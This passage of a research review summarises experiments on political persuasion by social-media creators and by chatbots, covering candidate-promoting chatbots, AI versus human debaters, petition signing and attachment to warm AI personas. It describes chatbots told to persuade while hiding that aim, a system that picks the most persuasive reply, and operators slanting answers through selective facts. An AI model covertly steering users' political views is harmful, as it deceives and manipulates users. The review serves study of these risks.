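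Political creators had more effect than mostly apolitical ones on views of the parties. Just before the election, their followers rated the Democratic Party about 3 points warmer on a 0 to 100 scale than the placebo group did. Afterwards, they were about 6 percentage points more likely than the placebo group to report having voted for Kamala Harris, but only about 3 points more likely than the control group. The vote result is fragile. House races showed no comparable difference, and in Senate races the followers of political creators were 7 to 8 points *less* likely than the placebo group to report voting for the Democrat. There is no obvious reason why progressive videos would help Harris and hurt Democratic Senate candidates, so chance may account for part of both results.

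The creators had no significant effect on voter registration, turnout or protest. The researchers checked registration and turnout against official voter records where participants allowed it. Merz and von Sikorski (2025), in *Social media influencers can increase collective political beliefs and actions*, found that influencer messages raised people's intentions to act politically, but people may not act on those intentions. Turnout in 2024 was also unusually high, which left fewer people to mobilise.

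An effect of 0.1 SD is small, but most political campaigning has a smaller one. Chmel and colleagues compare their results with an experiment that paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN for almost six hours a week. After four weeks, that experiment's effects on attitudes were slightly smaller than the ones they found. They also cite a review of experiments with campaign contact and advertising, which on average had no detectable effect on vote choice.

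### Why mostly apolitical creators might persuade more

Both kinds of progressive creator moved policy views and donations by similar amounts, although the mostly apolitical ones posted far fewer political videos. Participants watched roughly 60 videos from their five creators. At the rates above, about 12 of those videos were political in the mostly apolitical group and 46 in the other. If the total effects are equal, each political video from a mostly apolitical creator was on average almost four times as persuasive as one from a political creator.

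Chmel and colleagues attribute this to trust. By January, participants rated mostly apolitical creators about 0.3 points more trustworthy than political ones on a five-point scale. On this account, a creator who usually talks about food has built trust that makes an occasional video about health insurance more persuasive. Political creators instead persuade through volume, by becoming a regular source of political information. Their followers were 9.5 points more likely to say they would turn to creators first for it.

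A general-purpose chatbot resembles a mostly apolitical creator. Zu found political content in only about 4% of chatbot conversations. Such a small share would limit chatbots' political influence if influence depends on volume, but months of useful help with recipes and job applications might make people more receptive to the occasional political answer.

But the experiment does not establish that trust explains the difference. The researchers randomly assigned people to types of creator that differed in more than the number of political videos. The mostly apolitical group relied on explainers about four policy areas, the same four that the policy questions and donations covered. Political creators also made many videos on those subjects, but much of their output was about politicians and parties. Explaining hospital bills may change more minds about health policy than joking about Donald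 Trump, whoever the presenter is.

Dividing the total effect by the number of videos also assumes that each video adds about as much as the last. Suppose instead that the first dozen political videos account for nearly all the persuasion and the rest repeat what viewers have already heard. Both groups would then shift by the same amount, even if viewers trusted all the creators equally. The mostly apolitical creators would look four times as persuasive per video only because they posted fewer political videos. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have the same creators show different amounts of political content to randomly chosen viewers.

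The placebo group also complicates the results because it moved to the right. Before the election, its policy views were about 0.10 SD more conservative than the control group's. That shift accounts for about two-thirds of the 0.15 SD gap between the placebo group and followers of mostly apolitical creators. Chmel and colleagues reasonably suggest that the quizzes led people to spend more time on social media, where the average political video was to the right of this fairly liberal sample. If so, the placebo group is the better comparison, since it also spent more time there. But the evidence for the shift is weak. It was significant only at the 10% level, and not after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. If it was a fluke, comparisons with the placebo group exaggerate how far progressive creators changed policy views.

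The evidence for attachment is weaker than the evidence for trust. On average, participants felt a little less than "somewhat connected" to their creators, though they felt "very" or "extremely" connected to about a quarter of them. They did not feel significantly more connected to mostly apolitical creators than to political ones, so a closer relationship does not seem to explain why they trusted the apolitical creators more.

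Creators had larger effects on people who felt more connected to them, as one would expect if attachment increases persuasion. However, participants were not assigned to feel connected, and they reported the feeling after months of watching, so being persuaded by the videos might have made them like the creators more. Chmel and colleagues tried to address this by predicting each person's feelings from characteristics measured before the experiment, and found a similar but less precise pattern. This method still cannot separate the effect of attachment from the effects of other traits that make some people quicker both to bond with a creator and to change their minds.

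The group that received texts and emails is another useful comparison because it got similar messages without any creator to become attached to. Before the election, its policy views were not significantly different from those of either group with progressive creators. In January, followers of mostly apolitical creators gave 0.13 SD more to liberal causes than the text group did. Familiarity with the creators could explain this difference, but so could the quizzes, equally well, because nobody paid the text group to read its messages.

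### Whether ordinary followers would move further

Chmel and colleagues argue that their estimates may be a lower bound on creators' influence. Their participants had known the creators for less than five months and were paid to follow them. Someone who has chosen a creator and watched for years is probably more attached. After the quizzes ended, participants still watched several of their creators' videos each week, which suggests that some had come to like the creators.

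This is a good argument about attachment, but it doesn't show that the total effect on ordinary followers is larger. The quizzes made participants pay close attention to videos that an ordinary follower might scroll past. People who choose to follow a political creator also tend to agree with that creator already, so their views are less likely to change. In the experiment, progressive creators appeared to have smaller effects on Democrats than on other participants, although these estimates were imprecise. Kim and York studied the kind of long-standing, self-selected followers that the lower-bound argument is about, and those followers left when their influencers turned to politics.

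Chatbot users may be closer to the paid participants in that people who open ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet have not chosen it for its politics. An operator's slant would therefore reach many people who do not already share it.

### Influence with little or no relationship

A smaller experiment, *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2025), found that watching political influencers' videos increased students' negative emotions but had no apparent effect on their political attitudes. Landgrave explains in *TikTok doesn’t change minds—it changes moods* (Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine, 2026) that in 2023 the researchers randomly assigned political science students at the University of Missouri to watch Democratic-leaning, Republican-leaning or non-political videos every day for a week. The political videos were real, recently popular ones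 that relied on emotion more than argument.

Any of several differences between the studies could explain the result. A week may be too short for attachment to form, and attachment may be what persuades. Landgrave thinks longer exposure might matter. But Alsharawy and colleagues also used short emotional clips, while the mostly apolitical creators in the 2024 experiment had months to explain policies. Political science students may also have firmer opinions than most people their age.

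Another experiment shows that influencers can change opinions in minutes. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited more than 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some saw videos by influencers who portray China favourably, some saw Chinese state media, and others saw only unrelated entertainment. The influencers made people more favourable towards China, including its political system, while state media made them less favourable. Four minutes may be long enough for parasocial interaction, but it is hardly long enough for a parasocial relationship to form.

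Incerti and colleagues think both the messenger and the message contributed. The most effective influencer videos generally showed how advanced China's economy is, so state media might have done better with the same material. All participants knew beforehand that they might see content from the Chinese government, but an influencer's video does not look like government content. An operator who wants to steer people may need only a friendly stranger with no obvious sponsor.

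The best-known case from a real election is a long video that the German YouTuber Rezo published eight days before the 2019 European Parliament election, attacking the Christian Democratic parties, the CDU and CSU. More than 11.5 million users watched it before the election, and here too, many viewers had probably never followed the person speaking. Klüver (2024), in *Social Influencers and Election Outcomes*, found that the video caused the parties considerable vote losses.

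Klüver used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how two groups change over time when an event affects only one of them. For example, if support for a party falls by 4 points in the affected group and by 1 point in the other, the estimated effect of the event is a 3-point drop. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which is hard to guarantee in the last week of a campaign.

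Klüver argues that influencers act as digital opinion leaders and also shape the public agenda, meaning which issues people and the media pay attention to. Rezo could shape the agenda even among people who felt no closeness to him or had never watched him, because newspapers and broadcasters covered his video heavily and the CDU published a written reply. A chatbot that privately gave millions of people the same slanted answer would produce no such public event. It would have to persuade them one conversation at a time, but the party it disadvantaged might never find out and so never respond.

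## How far a conversation with a chatbot changes political opinions

In recent experiments, chatbots told to argue for one side mostly shifted people's views by 2 to 13 points on a 0 to 100 scale, in conversations of roughly 6 to 14 minutes. Most of that shift disappears within months.

### Candidates in three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 2,300 people talked with a chatbot before the 2024 American presidential election. The chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants first rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. Some then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, and the others picked a personal quality such as integrity. They explained in writing why their choice mattered and how the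 candidates differed on it. The researchers put these answers into the chatbot's prompt. The chatbot could search the web and had three exchanges to make its case.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report an average shift of 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate. People who had opposed that candidate moved most. Bailey and Torres report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025) that the pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. The pro-Trump chatbot shifted Harris supporters by a little over 2 points, according to the website Brewminate.

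The same team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Canada, 1,530 people talked with GPT, DeepSeek or Llama models that argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people talked with GPT or DeepSeek models that argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Brewminate reports an average shift of ten points for these two countries.

None of the three election experiments had a neutral conversation as a control, so these shifts are differences between people's ratings before and after the conversation. They may partly reflect changes that the arguments did not cause. For example, people who give an extreme rating the first time tend to give a slightly milder one the second time. Comparing the two chatbots with each other avoids this problem, because the experiments assigned people to them at random, but the gap then combines the effects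 of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. Canadians who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked with the pro-Poilievre one. The before-and-after gain for the pro-Carney chatbot was 5 points. In the United States, the equivalent gap for Harris was 3.1 points, and the pro-Harris chatbot's before-and-after gain was 2.1.

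American views of Trump were probably harder to shift because people had already heard so much about him. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. About 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which few can have had a long-settled opinion. Vargiu and Nai report effects of more than 10 points.

The American chatbots also raised the stated chance of voting among supporters of the candidate they promoted, by about 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. At least half of participants had already put their chance at 100, which left little room for a larger effect. Results in Canada and Poland were less consistent.

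Sources disagree about whether participants knew what the chatbot was for. According to the press release *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025), they were aware that it would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues told the American participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They revealed the chatbot's instructions only afterwards. Some participants must have guessed, since three messages in praise of Harris are hard to mistake for neutrality. Still, the American result is closer to a test of a concealed slant than the press release suggests. (A later section covers assistants with a hidden bias.)

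### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 participants, enough to compare many ways of building a persuasive chatbot. They covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and the average effect was 9.4 points. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average.

To find out how much the conversation itself contributed, the researchers had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking with it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. Conversations moved opinions by roughly 10 points and messages by roughly 7, so reading a message had about two-thirds of the effect.

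*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message in the United States. The two results may not conflict, because a smaller experiment can easily miss a gap of 3 points.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for messages that a model had tailored to the reader, and the British results are similar. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. They put the participant's opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and used such details to choose between possible replies. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than 1 point. Personalised slant therefore seems less dangerous than people often assume, or at least less necessary, because an operator could persuade nearly as well without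 knowing anything about the user beforehand. Adapting to people may still help, since every chatbot in these experiments could respond to what the participant typed, and the comparison only measured the effect of adding information about them.

Size mattered more, as a model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training could matter even more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

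The researchers also built a system to make chatbots more persuasive. At each turn, one model wrote at least 12 possible replies. A second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an operator does not need to own a leading model. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would shift people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they initially disagreed.

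### Against debaters, canvassers and adverts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four later experiments that compared chatbots with people. In the first three, British participants rated one of ten policy positions and then had a text conversation with either a human or a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, without being told which. Control participants chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to world champion debaters, and the best performers could win up to £1,000.

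| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | Top tenth or so of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
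| Coached elite debaters | The same, after about 8 more hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | About 13 |

During the coaching, debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only roughly 1 point, which was not statistically significant. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

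The AI lost its lead when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. It was then no more persuasive than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error under 2 points either way. So the AI did not seem to have better arguments or a more appealing manner than the best humans at the same length and pace.

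Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used campaign adverts as the benchmark instead. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American policies: raising the federal minimum wage to $15, and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. In the first experiment, four models argued for the immigration policy and raised the share of people who agreed with it by 20 percentage points, compared with an unrelated video. An advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points.

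The same models argued against the higher minimum wage and shifted nearly 14 people in every 100 to opposing it. A technical fault stopped the advert on this issue from playing, so the researchers estimated its effect at about 6 points by taking the result of an earlier experiment and adjusting it for differences between the participants.

These figures count people who switched to agreeing, so they cannot be compared with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. The chatbot also had more time, and can make many more points in seven turns than an advert can in less than a minute. This may not matter to a campaign that would otherwise use the advert. But many voters who will sit through an advert would not spend several minutes discussing the minimum wage.

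In the second experiment, which tested the leading models of late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7 people in every 100, GPT-5 shifted 15.6, Gemini 3 shifted 14.7 and Grok 4 shifted 11.8. All of them had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so the people hearing liberal arguments were conservatives on that issue and may have been easier to move. The difference therefore does not show that models argue better for liberal policies.

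### Many claims, delivered fast

The leading explanation for these effects is that chatbots change people's minds by giving them many *fact-checkable claims* in a short time. These are statements that someone could look up, such as how many jobs a city lost after it raised its minimum wage.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight chatbot prompts in their British experiments. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they told it to use particular techniques, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The prompt to use facts and evidence had the largest effect, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The prompt to appeal to moral values was less effective than the basic one. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

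The slowed-down AI provides more direct evidence because participants were randomly assigned to it. Slowing it down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant remaining difference between AI and human persuaders.

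However, the restriction changed more than the number of claims. Shorter replies also leave less room for answering objections, and a 90-second wait gives people time to think of counterarguments. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing. For example, a shop owner might ignore nine statistics about rent but remember one about payroll. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

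Lin and colleagues prevented some chatbots from using facts and evidence. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot then raised his share of intended votes by 2.5 points instead of 7.2, but the restriction made no significant difference to intended votes for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. Chen and colleagues add that forbidding a model to use facts may make its replies worse in general, so the missing facts alone may not explain the loss of persuasion.

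Their own results are the strongest evidence against a simple version of the explanation. They reused the British prompt that asked for facts and compared it with a plain request to persuade. Overall it gave no advantage. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 by about 3 points each, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Prominent use of sources and numbers had no association with how far people moved. Urging people to take a concrete step, such as calling their state representative, had the strongest. (A chatbot may do this mostly when the user is already coming round, so the urging need not be what persuaded them.)

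The two sets of findings do not directly contradict each other. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was, while the British researchers counted claims, and a reply can contain ten factual statements without naming a source. Replies were also much shorter in the American experiments, at around 110 words each. The amount of information probably explains much of the AI's lead over human typists. But instructing a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive, and GPT-5 evidently persuaded people in some other way.

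### The cost in accuracy

In the British experiments, an automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against human professionals, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. The most persuasive prompts and models tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

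These chatbots do not appear to persuade by making false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate, but the model was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims, since a model that has to find 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of reliable ones.

An operator who wants to steer people therefore doesn't need to lie. A selective list of accurate facts might work just as well, and a fact-checker would find no errors in it.

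When chatbots make false claims, users are poor at spotting them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Errors can favour one side even when nobody intends it. Lin and colleagues told the chatbots in all three of their election experiments to stick to facts, but in each country the ones supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven.

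### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters politically only if people act on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real British petitions, on subjects including nuclear weapons, electoral reform and the treatment of mother pigs. Its two experiments had 14,779 participants and used models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4. The models were instructed to persuade participants to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

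The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave more of their bonus to the organisation, but only £0.08 more on average.

The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The two effects were almost uncorrelated across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and the result was similar across the eight prompts in the second. Asking the model for facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight prompts, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how to act raised it by 21 points, and a prompt that let the model mix all the techniques raised it by nearly 24.

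Opinions and actions may still be related. The comparison is between versions of the chatbot, not between people, and eight or 15 versions is a small sample. The prompts in the second experiment also produced such similar numbers of signatures that a modest correlation would have been hard to detect.

The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. This effect on supporters resembles the small rise in intended turnout among supporters in the American election experiment. An operator who wanted one party to win might therefore gain something by prompting only its supporters to vote, which would involve no change of opinion to detect.

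Telling people what their money will do can persuade them to donate more. In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers competed to persuade people to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. The model, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, raised the average gift by 21p compared with a neutral chat, while the fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

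However, signing a petition and giving away a few pence are easy, and participants did both immediately after the conversation. A vote may come weeks later, in private, after a campaign in which voters have also heard from the other side.

### How long the effects last

Roughly two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the British experiments on 707 issues, and Vargiu and Nai report about a third for the American election experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a longer follow-up, from September 2026, in which 2,782 participants rated the same issues again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children,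 about four and a half months after the first.

These figures suggest that opinions drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet about 14% of the AI's effect remained. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. Even so, an effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

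The rapid early loss is a reason to expect conversations in the last week of a campaign to matter most.

Repetition is also important, and these experiments did not test it. Suppose a user has one persuasive conversation a month on the same issue, each conversation adds 10 points, and 40% of the total shift survives until the next one. The shift just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would level off just below 17. Repetition would mainly keep the effect from fading. These estimates may be too high, since the fourth conversation would probably repeat arguments from the first three. But someone who has heard the same view from a chatbot for a year might hold it more firmly than experiments with single conversations suggest.

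### What paid conversations leave out

Every participant in these experiments had agreed to take part in a paid study. In the British experiments on 707 issues, people also had to pass a short writing test first, which probably removed some who would have typed very little. Even willing participants wrote little. In the second American experiment on immigration and wages, the typical person typed 68 words in total and the chatbot typed 757.

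Outside a study, people can close the chat window, and many would. They also hear from friends, opponents and the news, which may cancel out a chatbot's influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that differences in how many people a message reaches tend to matter more than differences in how persuasive it is. Since so few of the conversations Zu classified were political, long arguments with a chatbot about tax policy must be rare.

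Some British participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. This may be the closest match to ordinary use, since someone who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure often reads one answer of about that length and leaves. The messages had an effect of roughly 7 points, which suggests that one answer could shift opinions. But they argued openly for a side, and an answer that has to pass as balanced would probably persuade less.

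A smaller American experiment had much weaker results. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had 266 people each consider one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group debated a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the opposite view. Another debated a version that was also given personal details about them. The third read a statement against their view and could search the web. Everyone spent at least ten minutes on the task.

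Opinions moved by an average of 0.75 points on a five-point scale in the reading group, 0.87 in the standard chatbot group and 0.93 in the personalised chatbot group. Neither chatbot group differed from the reading group by a statistically significant amount.

This is weaker evidence against persuasion than it looks, because the reading group also met an opposing argument. The experiment therefore tested whether debating a chatbot has any effect beyond that of reading, not whether a chatbot persuades at all. Each group had fewer than 90 people, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an advantage of nearly half a point for the standard chatbot, equivalent to more than 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The measure also counted any movement as change, including movement away from the chatbot's position.

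The chatbot's own change of position may be the more useful finding. It began by opposing the participant but moved an average of 1.2 points towards their view on the same scale, or 1.5 points if it had their personal details. It gave way most often when people appealed to emotion or described their own experiences. A persona that is merely given a political opinion may therefore drop much of it within ten minutes. The persuasive chatbots in the larger experiments, by contrast, had instructions to change the other person's mind.

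All these experiments also paired people with a stranger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, so the AI may not out-persuade a human whom people trust. None of the experiments tested a chatbot that participants already knew from daily use.

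## Attachment to AI personas, and whether it adds to persuasion

Some people become attached to a chatbot after using it every day for months. Researchers have measured this attachment in large trials, but they know much less about whether it makes people easier to persuade.

### Whether "parasocial" is the right word

Horton and Wohl wrote about presenters who could not hear their viewers, whereas a chatbot answers every message, may remember earlier conversations, and can pick up the user's tone. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the ability to reply as a key difference from television personae, because it makes the exchange reciprocal and encourages users to respond socially.

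The difference also affects measurement, because a television viewer who says on Hartmann and Goldhoorn's scale that the performer reacted to them is describing an illusion, while a chatbot user who gives the same answer may be describing what happened.

Much of the relationship is still one-sided. Most chatbots do nothing until the user writes again, whereas a friend who hears about a job interview might ring the next day to ask how it went. Chatbots also never need a favour in return. The operator has the control that Horton and Wohl attributed to the performer. It can change a persona's manner overnight or withdraw the persona altogether, and the user can only accept the change or leave.

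Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, write that users may increasingly perceive a deeper relationship with AI as it becomes more personalised and more able to act on its own. They are describing the user's experience and don't claim that the chatbot shares it.

The term "parasocial" therefore describes fairly well who controls the relationship, but it fits the conversation poorly because a chatbot replies to the user. Findings about presenters and influencers may not apply to chatbots, which can answer a user's objections but may also give way to them, as Jiang and colleagues found.

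### How many people use AI for company

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so many of that third may have tried it once or twice. Younger people and heavy AI users were the most likely to have done so. Kirk and colleagues also cite a report of companion use as high as 70% among American teenagers.

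Most of the British users (68%) had turned to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% to a product built for companionship. An operator who wanted to combine friendship with politics would therefore not need to attract people to a special app, because the same persona can comfort someone and later explain a ballot measure to them.

### A four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots

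The people surveyed then joined a four-week trial in which they talked with a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a freely available language model, for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly set how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, whether the conversations were about personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 89% of participants finished.

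The researchers set the degree of relationship-seeking with a *steering vector*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction.

Kirk and colleagues trained their steering vector on pairs of replies to the same message. One reply sought a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing personal interest in the user, and the other avoided one. They looked for a vector *v* that made the first kind of reply more likely when added to the model's activations and the second kind more likely when subtracted. Steering changes the normal activations *a* to *a* + λ*v*, where λ is the dose. The model was at its warmest at +1, behaved normally at 0 and was at its coldest at −1.

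A prompt could also tell a model to be warm, but a steering vector allows finer adjustments, and participants can't easily override it in conversation. In a separate test with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ while the text stayed about as coherent.

The table compares results for the warm settings (λ above 0) and the cold ones (λ below 0), either averaged over the trial or measured at its end. All scales run from 0 to 100.

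| Measure | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Found the AI engaging | 7.4 |
| Liked the AI | 5.4 |
| Found the AI helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Relied on the AI or its advice | 2.7 |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Saw the AI as more of a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
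| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

Even with these differences, participants on average still saw their AI as more of a tool than a friend.

Attachment and enjoyment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and fell at the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive displays of emotion put people off. They also used a model to score 100 leading AI models released from 2023 to 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had risen by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.3, so commercial chatbots were approaching the most attractive level, possibly without anyone aiming for it.

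The appeal of the warm settings faded. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness when the conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with warm settings. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking something and wanting it, as can happen with gambling. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimated one extra such case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

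Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid task. The payment cannot explain the gap between the warm and cold versions, because everyone received it.

At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. A comparison study gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again a month later. Their odds of saying goodbye after that session were about half as high. Repeated contact may explain the difference, though the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. On average, warm and cold settings produced similar numbers of goodbyes.

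People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, a difference about three times the effect of a warm setting. Memory had little effect on attachment, even though participants easily noticed it. This may be because warm versions seemed personalised even without memory. If attachment does lead to political influence, the attachment probably forms in conversations about work, health or family.

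The trial also collected data on political persuasion. Participants in the policy group chose from 25 topics, and the AI argued for the proposal. They rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The main paper does not report whether support changed, or whether warm versions of the AI changed it more than cold ones. It leaves the results of weekly tasks on moral dilemmas and charitable giving to a separate manuscript.

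Those ratings could provide a large test of whether warmth adds to political persuasion, since about 1,000 people had up to 20 policy conversations each. But the chatbot argued about policy every day, and few people would choose to use one like that. The results may not apply to an assistant that helps someone with job applications for months and then answers one question about a ballot measure.

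### Attachment to a new persona

The study by Hwang and colleagues suggests that people can bring an existing attachment style to an unfamiliar chatbot. It began with a survey of 303 people who already used AI companions. The companion's psychological impact on them, including how attached they felt, was most closely related to how capable of thinking and acting it seemed, how strong their parasocial experience was, and how engaged they were.

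The researchers then invited 110 of these people to talk once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a chatbot with no particular character. Those who saw their own companion in a certain way tended to see Study Bot that way too. From the third week, their perceptions of the two began to converge.

A new persona might therefore not need years to win over people who already have AI companions, but other people may take longer or never feel close to it. About a quarter of participants dropped out. If those who left were the ones who disliked Study Bot, the remaining group would look more attached than the full group was.

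People who only read such conversations react differently. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) asked more than 4,000 people in four countries to rate simulated conversations. Readers liked and trusted chatbots less when they showed companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal bond. This partly fits the dose-response curve, since some of the behaviours were extreme, such as claims of romance, but the readers also had no history with the chatbot. Someone who inspects a persona by reading transcripts may find its warmth off-putting and underestimate its appeal to the user.

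### Warmth and similarity in a single conversation

A friendly persona is not necessarily persuasive. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) treats persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested whether a warm manner makes an AI assistant more persuasive. In the study, 407 British adults read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered again.

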